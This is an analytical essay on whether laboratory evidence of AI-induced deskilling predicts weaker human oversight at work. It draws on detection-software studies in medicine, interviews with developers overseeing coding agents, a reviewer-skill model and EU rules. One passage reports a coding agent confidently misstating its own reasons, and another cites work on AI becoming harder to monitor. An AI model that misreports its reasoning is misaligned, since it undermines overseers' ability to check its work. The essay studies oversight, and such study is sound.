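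DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of this gap, and that differences in the kinds of nudge explain most of the rest. Most of the gap therefore did not come from the move into practice. Journals prefer trials with a clear effect, and a small trial can show one only if its estimate is large. For example, in a trial with 500 people in each group, where 26 percent of the control group do what a letter asks, the difference between the groups has to reach about 5.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, any significant gain will be nearly four times the true effect or more.

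The laboratory estimates from the AI experiments may therefore need correcting before anyone applies them to workplaces. The fraction effect more than halved when Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with fairer exclusions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example from research on handing mental work to machines. In 2011, psychologists reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later. The result became a foundation of the field, but parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate.

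### The first detection software for mammograms

Medicine offers closer comparisons, because doctors have used detection software both in early studies and in ordinary practice. American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. In an early study, Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists at one breast centre read 12,860 mammograms, first alone and then with the software's marks. The radiologists found 41 cancers alone and another 8 after seeing the marks, an increase of almost 20 percent. But they knew the marks were coming, so their first look may have been less careful than usual.

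*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found that the early gain had vanished once the software was common. The study used records of about 626,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read at 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it. They correctly cleared 91.6 percent of healthy women with it and 91.4 percent without it.

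Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who caught 87 percent of cancers alone would catch about 78 percent with the software. The software was not randomly assigned, so the mammograms read with it may have differed from those read without it. But the result fits the British eye-tracking study, in which readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Since the 107 radiologists did better when the software was off, automation bias is a more natural explanation than deskilling.

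That disappointing result did not hold for later software either. In a large Swedish screening trial that began in 2021, AI that also sorted the mammograms by risk raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

### Colonoscopy with the software on

CADe for colonoscopy has been tested in far more randomised trials. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) describes a meta-analysis of 44 of them, with 36,201 cases. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* gives pooled adenoma detection rates of 36.7 percent without the software and 44.7 percent with it. Many of the extra adenomas were tiny, and the detection rate for advanced growths rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent.

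Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tested the software in ordinary conditions, installing it for three months in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit. They provided the usual training and did not discuss what they hoped to find. Endoscopists switched the software on in 97 percent of examinations. Their adenoma detection rate was 40.1 percent, compared with 41.8 percent before the software was installed.

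Ladabaum and colleagues write that their results "contrast sharply" with those of the randomised trials, but their study was too small to rule out either no effect or the effect found in the trials. When they compared the change with that at five other units without the software, the odds ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56. The rates in the pooled trials correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.39, well inside that range.

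A meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues has the same problem. It combined eight non-randomised studies of everyday use, in which the ADR was 44 percent with CADe and 38 percent without. The difference was not statistically significant, and MDedge quotes the researchers as questioning whether the software has any benefit. But the 6-point difference is close to the 8 points found in the trials, and the uncertainty was large enough to include 8.

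The largest study of routine practice gives a much more precise estimate. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) studied a programme that gave CADe to randomly selected American veterans' hospitals and clinics, using data from about 334,000 colonoscopies. The ADR rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it. The software therefore seems to have added about 4.9 percentage points, roughly 60 percent of the gain in the pooled trials.

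The study measured the effect of having the software available, so part of the shortfall may come from endoscopists who left it off. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three quarters of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said they used it in more than 80 percent of screening and surveillance examinations.

Endoscopists at every level improved by similar amounts, although Dominitz had expected those with lower detection rates to benefit most. Among those who started with an ADR below 40 percent, 55 percent of those given the software reached that level, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Without the control group, the software would have appeared to cause all of the improvement. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* (Claassen, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) had no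 control group. It reported a rise in ADR from 30.1 to 35.8 percent among three doctors at a rural hospital, and their growing experience may account for some of that rise.

Several recent randomised trials found smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of 914 patients, found that the software made no significant difference to the performance of 10 experienced examiners.

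| Study | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled randomised trials | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.39 |
| Veterans' facilities, before and after | 50.7% | 54.9% | 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Stanford, before and after | 41.8% | 40.1% | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56) |
| German private practices | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.07 (0.82 to 1.41) |

The odds ratios for the two American studies compare the change in detection rates at facilities with CADe to the change at facilities without it. The other two are calculated directly from the detection rates, without adjustment.

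A true odds ratio of 1.22 would fit every study in the table except perhaps the pooled trials. The studies at Stanford and in the German practices may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit that was clear in the veterans' study.

That explanation fits some larger trials less well. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* describes a Spanish trial of 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Endoscopists found advanced growths in 34.8 percent of patients with the software and 34.6 percent without it, and the ADR did not differ either. Zimmermann-Fraedrich, Sehner and colleagues (2025) also found no effect in a large randomised study at many centres, *No Effect of Computer-Aided Diagnosis on Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection*. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,356 people in Taiwan for *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in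 High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* and found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup, mostly from very small adenomas.

One possible reason for the difference is that endoscopists in many trials knew they were helping to judge a new technology and may have searched more carefully when it was on. But Ladabaum and colleagues also suggest ways the benefit could disappear in everyday use, with opposite implications for loss of skill. Endoscopists may dismiss the software's correct prompts, in which case they have little reason to lose skill. Or they may trust the software too much and expose the bowel lining less thoroughly, so that the extra polyps it marks make up for others that never appear on the screen. In that case, the detection rate would stay flat even though the endoscopists' own work had become worse.

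The veterans' study can't settle this, because it did not test how well endoscopists worked without CADe after they had used it. The time they spent withdrawing the camera did not change significantly, which is some evidence that they were not rushing their searches.

Its results also concern adenomas rather than cancer, the outcome patients care about. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that in a large set of American health records, the rate of interval cancers, which appear between scheduled examinations, was nearly half as high with AI as in earlier practice. Comparisons with earlier practice are weak evidence, as the Polish study showed. According to Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), a large European trial randomised by site should provide better evidence on cancer cases and deaths.

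### Volunteers and professionals on the same task

When a result differs between the laboratory and a clinic, the participants, the task and the incentives usually differ too, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. A few of the experiments on wrong AI advice come closer to isolating the effect of the participants, because lay people and doctors did much the same task.

Results from lay volunteers predicted doctors' results well in Vinas and colleagues' experiments with an imaginary drug, but poorly in Orson Xu's study of skin conditions. Anyone who had tested only the lay volunteers in Xu's study and assumed primary care doctors would respond the same way would have predicted a large harm that did not occur.

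If the doctors' knowledge of real skin conditions explains the difference, volunteers may also be a poor guide to how the engineer would handle an AI's mistakes in refund code. However, both experiments left the AI in place, so they don't show whether professionals lose less than volunteers in a withdrawal test.

### Direction and size

In Mitchell's collection, 86 percent of laboratory effects had the same direction in the field. It is therefore reasonable to expect a well-established finding to have the same direction in the workplace. The collection is weaker evidence for the direction of small effects, and very weak evidence for how large an effect will be.

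A rough calculation for the second fraction experiment shows how weakly its result predicts the effect at work. The loss of 0.19 standard deviations corresponds to an r of about 0.095. If field effects scatter around laboratory effects as they did in Mitchell's data, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in r, then about two times in three the effect at work would fall between a gain of 0.17 standard deviations and a loss of 0.57. A company with 40 code reviewers could not plan around that range, because it includes no effect, a small benefit and a loss three times as large as the one in the experiment.

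Even this range covers only the move from the laboratory to a workplace, with roughly the same cause and outcome, and not a change from ten minutes of AI help to five years. Coppock and Green describe a laboratory study of voting that measured its outcome about 90 seconds after the intervention, while a comparable field study waited several days. Even that gap, which is long for this research, is tiny compared with the engineer's five years.

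Benefits often shrink in practice, but a company can't assume that harms will too. The early mammography study found more cancers with the software, and the possible harm appeared only over years of routine use. A harm that depends on people trusting a machine could be small in a first session and grow as they get used to it.

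## From a weaker individual to weaker oversight

Suppose that five years with an agent do make the engineer worse at finding bugs, so that she catches 50 percent of the serious ones instead of 70. If she is the only safeguard, more bugs will reach customers. But a second reviewer could more than make up for her decline. If a colleague also catches 50 percent, and their misses are independent, together they catch 75 percent.

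Two reviewers catch fewer bugs between them if they tend to miss the same ones. If both start from the AI tool's summary, both may skip the refund function, and then the second reviewer adds very little. People and software can also miss the same things, as the readers and the AI may have done in the breast-screening cohort.

In the cancer clinics that Ehsan and colleagues studied, a doctor needed a physicist and a dosimetrist, the specialist who drafts the plan, to complete a treatment plan. That makes one person's rusty intuition less dangerous, as long as the others don't simply accept the AI's proposal.

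The company can also keep the engineer in practice, for example by having reviewers take turns working without the AI tool for a week. Some safeguards don't depend on reviewers. If the bank rejects any second payment with the same reference number, the double refund does no harm even if nobody spots the bug. Where measures like these work, the sixth link of the inference breaks.

Oversight can also fail while her skill stays intact, and retraining her would not fix those failures. If she reviews 20 changes in an eight-hour day, she has 24 minutes for each. If the agent starts producing 60, she has 8 minutes for each and will miss bugs she could easily have found before. She might also find the double refund but have no authority to stop the release, or the agent might release the code before she reads it.

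### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could do, for instance by listing things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the result.

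The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers think this was because small tasks finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Developers who hand over longer tasks may not be able to rely on checking at the end. One interviewee said that an agent that had gone off track could not be steered back, so it was better to stop it and start again.

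Reviewing the finished code was hard for reasons unrelated to lost skill. There was a lot of it, and the developers understood it less well because they had not written it. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

Many therefore took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed it. The double refund could go unnoticed in all three cases. The plan would describe the function as refunding the customer, the tests would pass unless one simulated a slow server, and the code would look ordinary.

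Some developers also trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. After reviewing every line, the developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Thirteen of the 17 developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were still new. Years of not using their skills therefore probably don't explain the shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more information than anyone could check. Not everyone took them, and one developer insisted on reading and approving every line.

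The study can't show how many bugs the shortcuts let through, because it relied on what developers said about their work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. In Khojah's eye-tracking experiment, practitioners looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. Some developers may therefore check more carefully than the interviews suggest, at least when they know someone is watching.

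### A model of skill and checking

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. They measure detection in a way that also takes account of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch every bug. The measure, called d′, is

d′ = z(share of bugs caught) − z(share of sound changes rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.645.

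Suppose the engineer catches 60 percent of bugs in a test and wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound changes. Her d′ is about 1.5. A year later she catches 50 percent of bugs and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. She finds fewer bugs because she has become more reluctant to reject a change, though she can tell good code from bad at least as well as before.

In the model, the reviewers' skill and the checker each add to the square of d′:

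d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

The 0.25 is what people manage without specialised training. The checker adds 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and nothing when it fails. Skill fades by 15 percent per period, and practice and training top it up:

skill next period = 0.85 × skill now + practice and training

The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, trying to minimise the sum of that cost and the harm from missed errors. Its managers foresee the loss of skill, so the loss is not caused by complacency.

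They still let skill decline when the checker is good, because skill then adds little to detection. Raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53 to 87 percent with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with the strongest.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
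| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The model also assumes that skill fades without practice, so it shows what could follow if AI use causes deskilling but provides no evidence that it does.

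One result from the model counts against inferring weaker oversight from weaker individual skill. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time. When an outage begins, reviewers at the organisation with the strongest checker typically have less than a tenth of the skill of those at the organisation with the weakest. Yet over a long period, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent.

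During outages the order reverses. The organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, and the other misses 23.0 percent. This matters more if errors cluster in outages, as they might if a software update both disables the checker and introduces bugs. On these figures, the organisation with the strongest checker would miss a larger share of errors overall if more than about 40 percent of them arrived during outages, assuming neither organisation changed its practice or training.

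### When the checker fails

Reviewers can catch more errors immediately, without any new skill, if they reject more changes. The 21.5 percent in the table assumes that they wrongly reject 5 percent of sound changes. Their d′ is therefore

z(21.5%) − z(5%) = −0.789 + 1.645 = 0.856

If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their d′ stays the same, so

z(share caught) = 0.856 + z(20%) = 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014

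A z of 0.014 corresponds to 50.6 percent, so they now catch about half of the errors instead of about a fifth. The engineer would then wrongly hold up about four of her 20 daily changes instead of one. The company could also use a second checking tool, delay releases or suspend refunds until the first tool is working again.

Training takes longer to help. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent per period and starts training when the checker fails. The training has no effect until four periods later. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it is below the required level for three periods. To still have 1 at the end of those three periods, it must start with S, where

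S × 0.9³ = 1

S = 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372

On the first day, the team therefore needs about 37 percent more skill than the task requires. This figure is also an illustration. It may overstate what the engineer's team needs, because once her tool fails she has to review every change without it, and that practice could slow or reverse the loss of skill.

All of this assumes the organisation knows the checker has failed. When the engineer's tool passes over the refund function, it keeps running and commenting on other lines, so nobody has a reason to reject more changes or start training. The recovery in the last column of the table would therefore not begin.

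An organisation may also keep too little skill because other people bear some of the harm from its mistakes. In the model, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent if it bore all the harm. A regulator could require at least 50 percent detection during any outage. For an organisation that bears all the harm, this would raise costs by about 15 percent with the strongest checker and add nothing with the other two.

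### Measuring what a team can catch

Gan and Gan propose a way to replace the invented numbers with real ones. A company would take these steps:

1. Name the error, such as a payment sent twice, and decide what share of these errors reviewers must catch, with how many false alarms and how quickly.
2. Test reviewers with and without the checker on cases they haven't seen and whose correct answers are known. If real errors are too rare, plant some.
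3. Test the checker alone on the same cases.
4. Repeat the tests over time and record each person's practice and training, to estimate how fast skill fades and what restores it.
5. Find out how long new reviewers take to become competent and how many are already in training.

The third step can reveal automation bias. Suppose d′² is 2.71 for the reviewers alone and 6.25 for the checker alone. If their evidence is independent and the reviewers make full use of the checker's, their combined d′² should be 8.96. If it is only 7, either the reviewers and the checker miss many of the same errors or the reviewers defer to the checker when they shouldn't.

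Planting errors avoids the wait for serious bugs, which the engineer meets only about once every five weeks. But the results show only how well people find the kinds of error that were planted, and making errors more common than usual may make reviewers more alert.

The tests also have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 for a team like the one with the middle checker. If that team stopped all practice and training, its d′² would fall by only 0.37 in one period, so a single retest could easily miss the decline. The engineer would need ten working days to review all 200 cases. Forty reviewers could do five cases each, but the company would then learn about the team and very little about her.

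### Rules that require practice

Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. US federal regulations (eCFR) require operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

Operators also take an operating test every year. In the standard training programme, they practise handling a loss of coolant or electrical power every year and a malfunction in an automatic control system every two years, and can do so on a simulator. These exercises matter because an operator could work every required shift without facing an emergency.

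The rule for airline pilots is simpler. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in a suitable simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

Meeting such a minimum doesn't guarantee that a skill is intact. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and colleagues' study made about seven landings every 90 days, more than twice the American minimum, but long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than short-haul ones. The American rule also doesn't require pilots to fly the landings by hand, and auditors found in 2016 that the FAA couldn't tell how often they did.

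Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, regular tests, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch. If a company counted only hours, its reviewers could meet the requirement and still miss the double refund.

### What European law will require

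The EU's AI Act contains no such minimum. Under the current legal text, given on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output, stop them safely and stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with altered advice even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically.

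The Act requires a second reviewer in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained overseers and give them authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system's use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk. These duties address some of the ways oversight can fail even without deskilling, such as when an overseer finds a bug but lacks the authority to stop the release.

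None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Most systems already in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using older detection software without these duties, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The same regulation weakened a broader duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

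The engineer's agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, because it writes payment software and doesn't itself decide who gets a job or a loan. If so, the law lets her employer decide whether she keeps her skills and has enough time to use them.

### When the AI becomes harder to check

Oversight may also weaken because the AI changes. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. According to the institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report draws on 25 expert interviews, so it mainly records what specialists expect.

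Even a highly skilled engineer can judge only what she can see. Suppose her agent used to write out its reasoning before changing any code, and a newer version writes almost nothing. She would have less information for judging its work, and so would a colleague who had never used AI. Some of the developers in Dhanorkar's study already distrusted these explanations. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, and reported being unable to tell when because it sounded so confident.

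Practice can restore lost skill, but it can't supply information that the agent doesn't record. To address that gap, the company would need better logs, tighter limits on what the agent may do, or another way to test its work.

Over five years, both kinds of decline could happen at once, because the company will probably replace the agent several times while the engineer gets less practice. A fall in the share of bugs she catches then won't show which is responsible. To find out, the company could save a set of the original agent's changes, with known bugs that she has never seen, and mix some of them into her tests each year. If she does as well as before on the original agent's changes but worse on the current agent's, her skill has lasted and the agent has become harder to check.

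## What evidence each conclusion requires

The fraction experiments can be informative even though adding fractions for $2.60 is unlike overseeing an AI. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that researchers often do not intend to predict life outside the laboratory. They may want to test a theory that implies a certain result under laboratory conditions, or to find out what can happen, "even if it rarely does".

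One sound experiment on Prolific can refute the claim that ten minutes of AI help never leaves people worse at working alone, because the claim is false if this happens to anyone. An odd task or sample therefore matters very little for refuting it. The experiment can't show how common the effect is, how large it is elsewhere, or whether it happens to engineers.

The comparison must be sound. The first fraction experiment doesn't meet this requirement because its exclusions were uneven, but the second roughly does. The possibility it demonstrates is also narrower than it sounds. Liu and colleagues warn against treating their results as broad evidence that AI lowers independent ability on all tasks. At a minimum, they write, AI help displaces the practice through which people develop lasting competence, but a volunteer can miss ten minutes of practice without losing any skill she already had.

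Mook also thought that artificial conditions can strengthen a generalisation, which is true when those conditions should have prevented the effect. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but altered advice still lowered the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If trained doctors follow wrong advice, untrained ones probably do too. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, participants had little incentive to keep trying, so a loss there is a weak reason to expect one where people have more at stake.

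### What makes a good stand-in

Researchers who test antidepressants on rats face a harder version of the same problem, since they can't ask a rat how it feels. In 1984 Paul Willner proposed three criteria for judging whether an animal is a good model of depression. According to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, face validity means the animal's behaviour resembles patients' symptoms, construct validity means the behaviour has similar causes, and predictive validity means treatments that work in patients also work in the animal.

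The fraction experiments have little face validity as a model of code review, but this is less damaging than it seems. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* points out that the tests used on rodents involve behaviour that people don't show, and that researchers accept the tests mainly because antidepressants reverse that behaviour. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article about laboratory research on aggression, also argues that the meaning people give to a situation matters more than how realistic it looks. A simulated code review with perfectly realistic screens and flat pay might therefore predict the engineer's behaviour less well than a puzzle she badly wanted to solve.

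Construct validity is a bigger problem, because the inference about oversight assumes that the engineer forgets through disuse, while the volunteers' lower scores probably came from missed practice, low effort or annoyance. Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment works better as a model of the engineer's younger colleague, who also let an AI do the work he would have learned from.

*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* sets out Willner's demanding version of predictive validity, in which a model has to identify effective drugs of several types without missing any or including ineffective ones. More potent drugs should also be more potent in the model. The equivalent for AI would be that the kinds of help that do harm in ten minutes also do harm over months, and the kinds that are harmless in ten minutes stay harmless.

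For learners, the few results so far suggest that short experiments can predict longer-term effects. In the Turkish school experiment, an ordinary chatbot harmed students' learning within a session, while a tutor that gave hints did not. Over longer periods, chess players were held back when they could ask for the best move, while a hint-giving tutor did not harm students in Tennessee, although they barely used it. The pattern holds less well for professionals. Based on the fraction experiments, one would have expected the patent lawyers to do worse when they reviewed a draft alone, but they did better.

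*Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* also notes that researchers can confirm predictive validity only once the outcome is known. A company would need the five-year results to know whether a ten-minute test predicts them. It could learn something sooner by checking whether the test predicts results at three months.

### Four gaps between the laboratory and the job

In a 1963 textbook quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014), Campbell and Stanley ask to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements a result applies. The fraction experiments differ from the engineer's job in all four respects.

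| | Fraction experiments | The engineer's job |
|---|---|---|
| People | Paid online volunteers | Professional software engineers |
| Treatment | About ten minutes with a chatbot | Five years with an agent |
| Outcome | Three fraction problems, solved or skipped | Serious bugs missed |
| Setting | Flat pay, no penalty, no colleagues | A salary, a manager, other reviewers |

Studies that fill one gap in the evidence leave others. The experiments with wrong AI advice tested radiologists and counted actual mistakes, but the radiologists used the AI for only hours and still had it when their mistakes were counted. The studies of airline pilots covered professionals over long periods, but the clearest differences were between pilots with more and less practice.

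Research papers usually list these gaps as limitations. Pearl and Bareinboim think this is too easy, writing that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Anyone who extends a ten-minute result to five years assumes, for example, that the effect keeps the same direction throughout. Writing that assumption down lets others test it.

Predicting the direction of an effect requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. If researchers found a loss among volunteers and doctors, on fractions and code, and after a day and a year, they could reasonably expect a loss in the engineer too, because the engineer's case would fall within the range they had tested. In the actual results, the volunteers who worked on fractions showed a loss, but the Middlebury students and the patent lawyers showed gains.

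### Reweighting the people

One of the four gaps has a mathematical remedy. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a trial in Los Angeles whose organisers want to know what would happen in New York, where people are older. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the organisers can take the result for each age group and average the results using New York's mix of ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

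Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment and z is the age group. The term do(x) means that researchers imposed the treatment rather than observing who chose it. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means summing over all age groups.

The same calculation works for a difference between an AI group and a control group. Suppose a withdrawal test on code review shows an average loss of 6 points, with beginners losing more than experienced programmers.

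| | Loss in the experiment | Share of volunteers | Share of the company's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 7 points | 75% | 10% |
| Experienced programmers | 3 points | 25% | 90% |

In the experiment, the average loss is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6 points. For the company, it is 0.10 × 7 + 0.90 × 3 = 3.4 points, because most of its reviewers are experienced.

Reweighting works only if the trait that defines the groups is the one that matters. Suppose the researchers recorded job titles instead of experience, and the company has more "senior" reviewers than the experiment did only because it promotes people sooner. The mix of experience is the same, so the right forecast is still 6 points, and reweighting by title would wrongly cut it to 3.4. If the company's seniors really were more experienced, some reweighting would be necessary. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language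 skills as a stand-in for age, and show that the same data can fit both situations, so researchers have to know why the two populations differ.

### When the sample contains no professionals

If the experiment had included only beginners, the table would not include the 3-point loss among experienced programmers. The forecast would be 0.10 × 7 + 0.90 × e, where e is that unknown loss. If experienced programmers lose 10 points, the company loses 9.7 on average. If they gain 4, which the patent lawyers' results make conceivable, the company gains 2.9. Recruiting more beginners would not narrow this range.

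Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, studied the same problem with a trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. Some messages offered a home testing kit and others a walk-in appointment. The researchers removed the women from the trial data, then tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 percent of patients were women. Among the men, 53 percent took a test when offered a kit and 21 percent when offered an appointment, a difference of 32 points. If women responded in the same way, the effect at the clinic would also be about 32 points. If the kits made no difference to women, it would be only about 14 points (setting aside differences in age).

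Zivich and colleagues compare three ways out:

- Answer the question only for men. At the software company, this would mean a forecast for the 4 beginners among its 40 reviewers and none for the other 36.
- Assume that women respond as men do, or that experienced programmers respond as beginners do.
- Bring in outside evidence about the missing group, with a range of plausible values to reflect how uncertain it is.

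Zivich and colleagues argue that the third option makes the weakest assumptions, even though it looks the most speculative. Treating women exactly like men is also a guess about women, and it leaves no room for uncertainty. The researchers still had the women's data, so they could check the answers. Neither of the simpler methods answered the clinic's question accurately, but the third did when the outside evidence was good. For the engineer, that evidence would have to come from endoscopists, pilots and patent lawyers, and it would give a very wide range of answers.

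Some engineers probably take part in studies on Prolific. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines the people to whom a result can carry over as those who, given the traits that change the effect, had some chance of being in the experiment. Recording more facts about the volunteers can reveal who is missing from that group, but it does not enlarge the group.

Even a sample made up entirely of engineers would not remove the difference in treatment, because none of the volunteers spent five years with an agent between the start of the experiment and the test. The formula cannot correct for this because it only changes how much weight each person gets.

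### Skipped fractions and missed bugs

Another difficulty is that the outcomes differ. The fraction experiments use skipped problems as a measure of giving up, and anyone who applies the result to oversight is treating skipped problems as a surrogate outcome for missed bugs.

In medicine, a treatment can improve the surrogate outcome that researchers measure and still do harm by some other route. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a 1989 trial in which treatment suppressed irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, but increased deaths from them. A drug for severe sepsis brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours, but it also increased deaths.

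Skipping could mislead in a similar way. A skip and a wrong answer score the same on a fraction problem, but in code review a skipped change can go to a colleague, while a wrong approval lets the bug through, which in a payment system could mean sending a refund twice. Suppose two reviewers each see 10 faulty changes and reject 6. The first passes 3 to a colleague because she can't work them out, and wrongly approves 1. The second wrongly approves the other 4. The first reviewer gave up more often but let through fewer bugs, provided that the colleague catches the 3 she passed on.

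It is also unclear how well skipping measures giving up, partly because people probably skip problems they find difficult. Liu and colleagues call skipping "a clear measure of motivation and persistence, independent of ability". But in the second fraction experiment, the skip rate among controls, who never had AI, was 6 percentage points higher on the hard test problems than on the easy pretest problems. Boredom may explain part of this increase.

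In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. In his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, breaks this down into four conditions. Applied to AI, they look like this:

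| Condition | Evidence for skipped fractions |
|---|---|
| AI use increases the share of bugs people later miss | The experiments did not measure it |
| AI use increases skipping | Clear in two experiments, uncertain in the largest |
| People who skip more fractions miss more bugs | The experiments did not measure it |
| AI use has no further effect on missed bugs once skipping is taken into account | Very unlikely |

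Liu's results give reason to doubt the last condition, because skipping accounts for at most about half of the gap in solved problems. If skipping isn't a complete proxy for success on the same three fraction problems, it is unlikely to be one for bugs missed years later.

Few surrogates would meet this last condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. But in practice it can also be too easy to meet, because researchers often check only that the remaining effect is not statistically significant, and few effects reach significance in a small study. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

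The multiple sclerosis study suggests how to design a useful test. Its researchers checked whether relapses in the first year could stand in for disability at two years, using patients for whom they had both measures. Someone could likewise give 200 code reviewers a ten-minute withdrawal test, then follow them for a year to see whether those who did worst on it later missed the most planted bugs.

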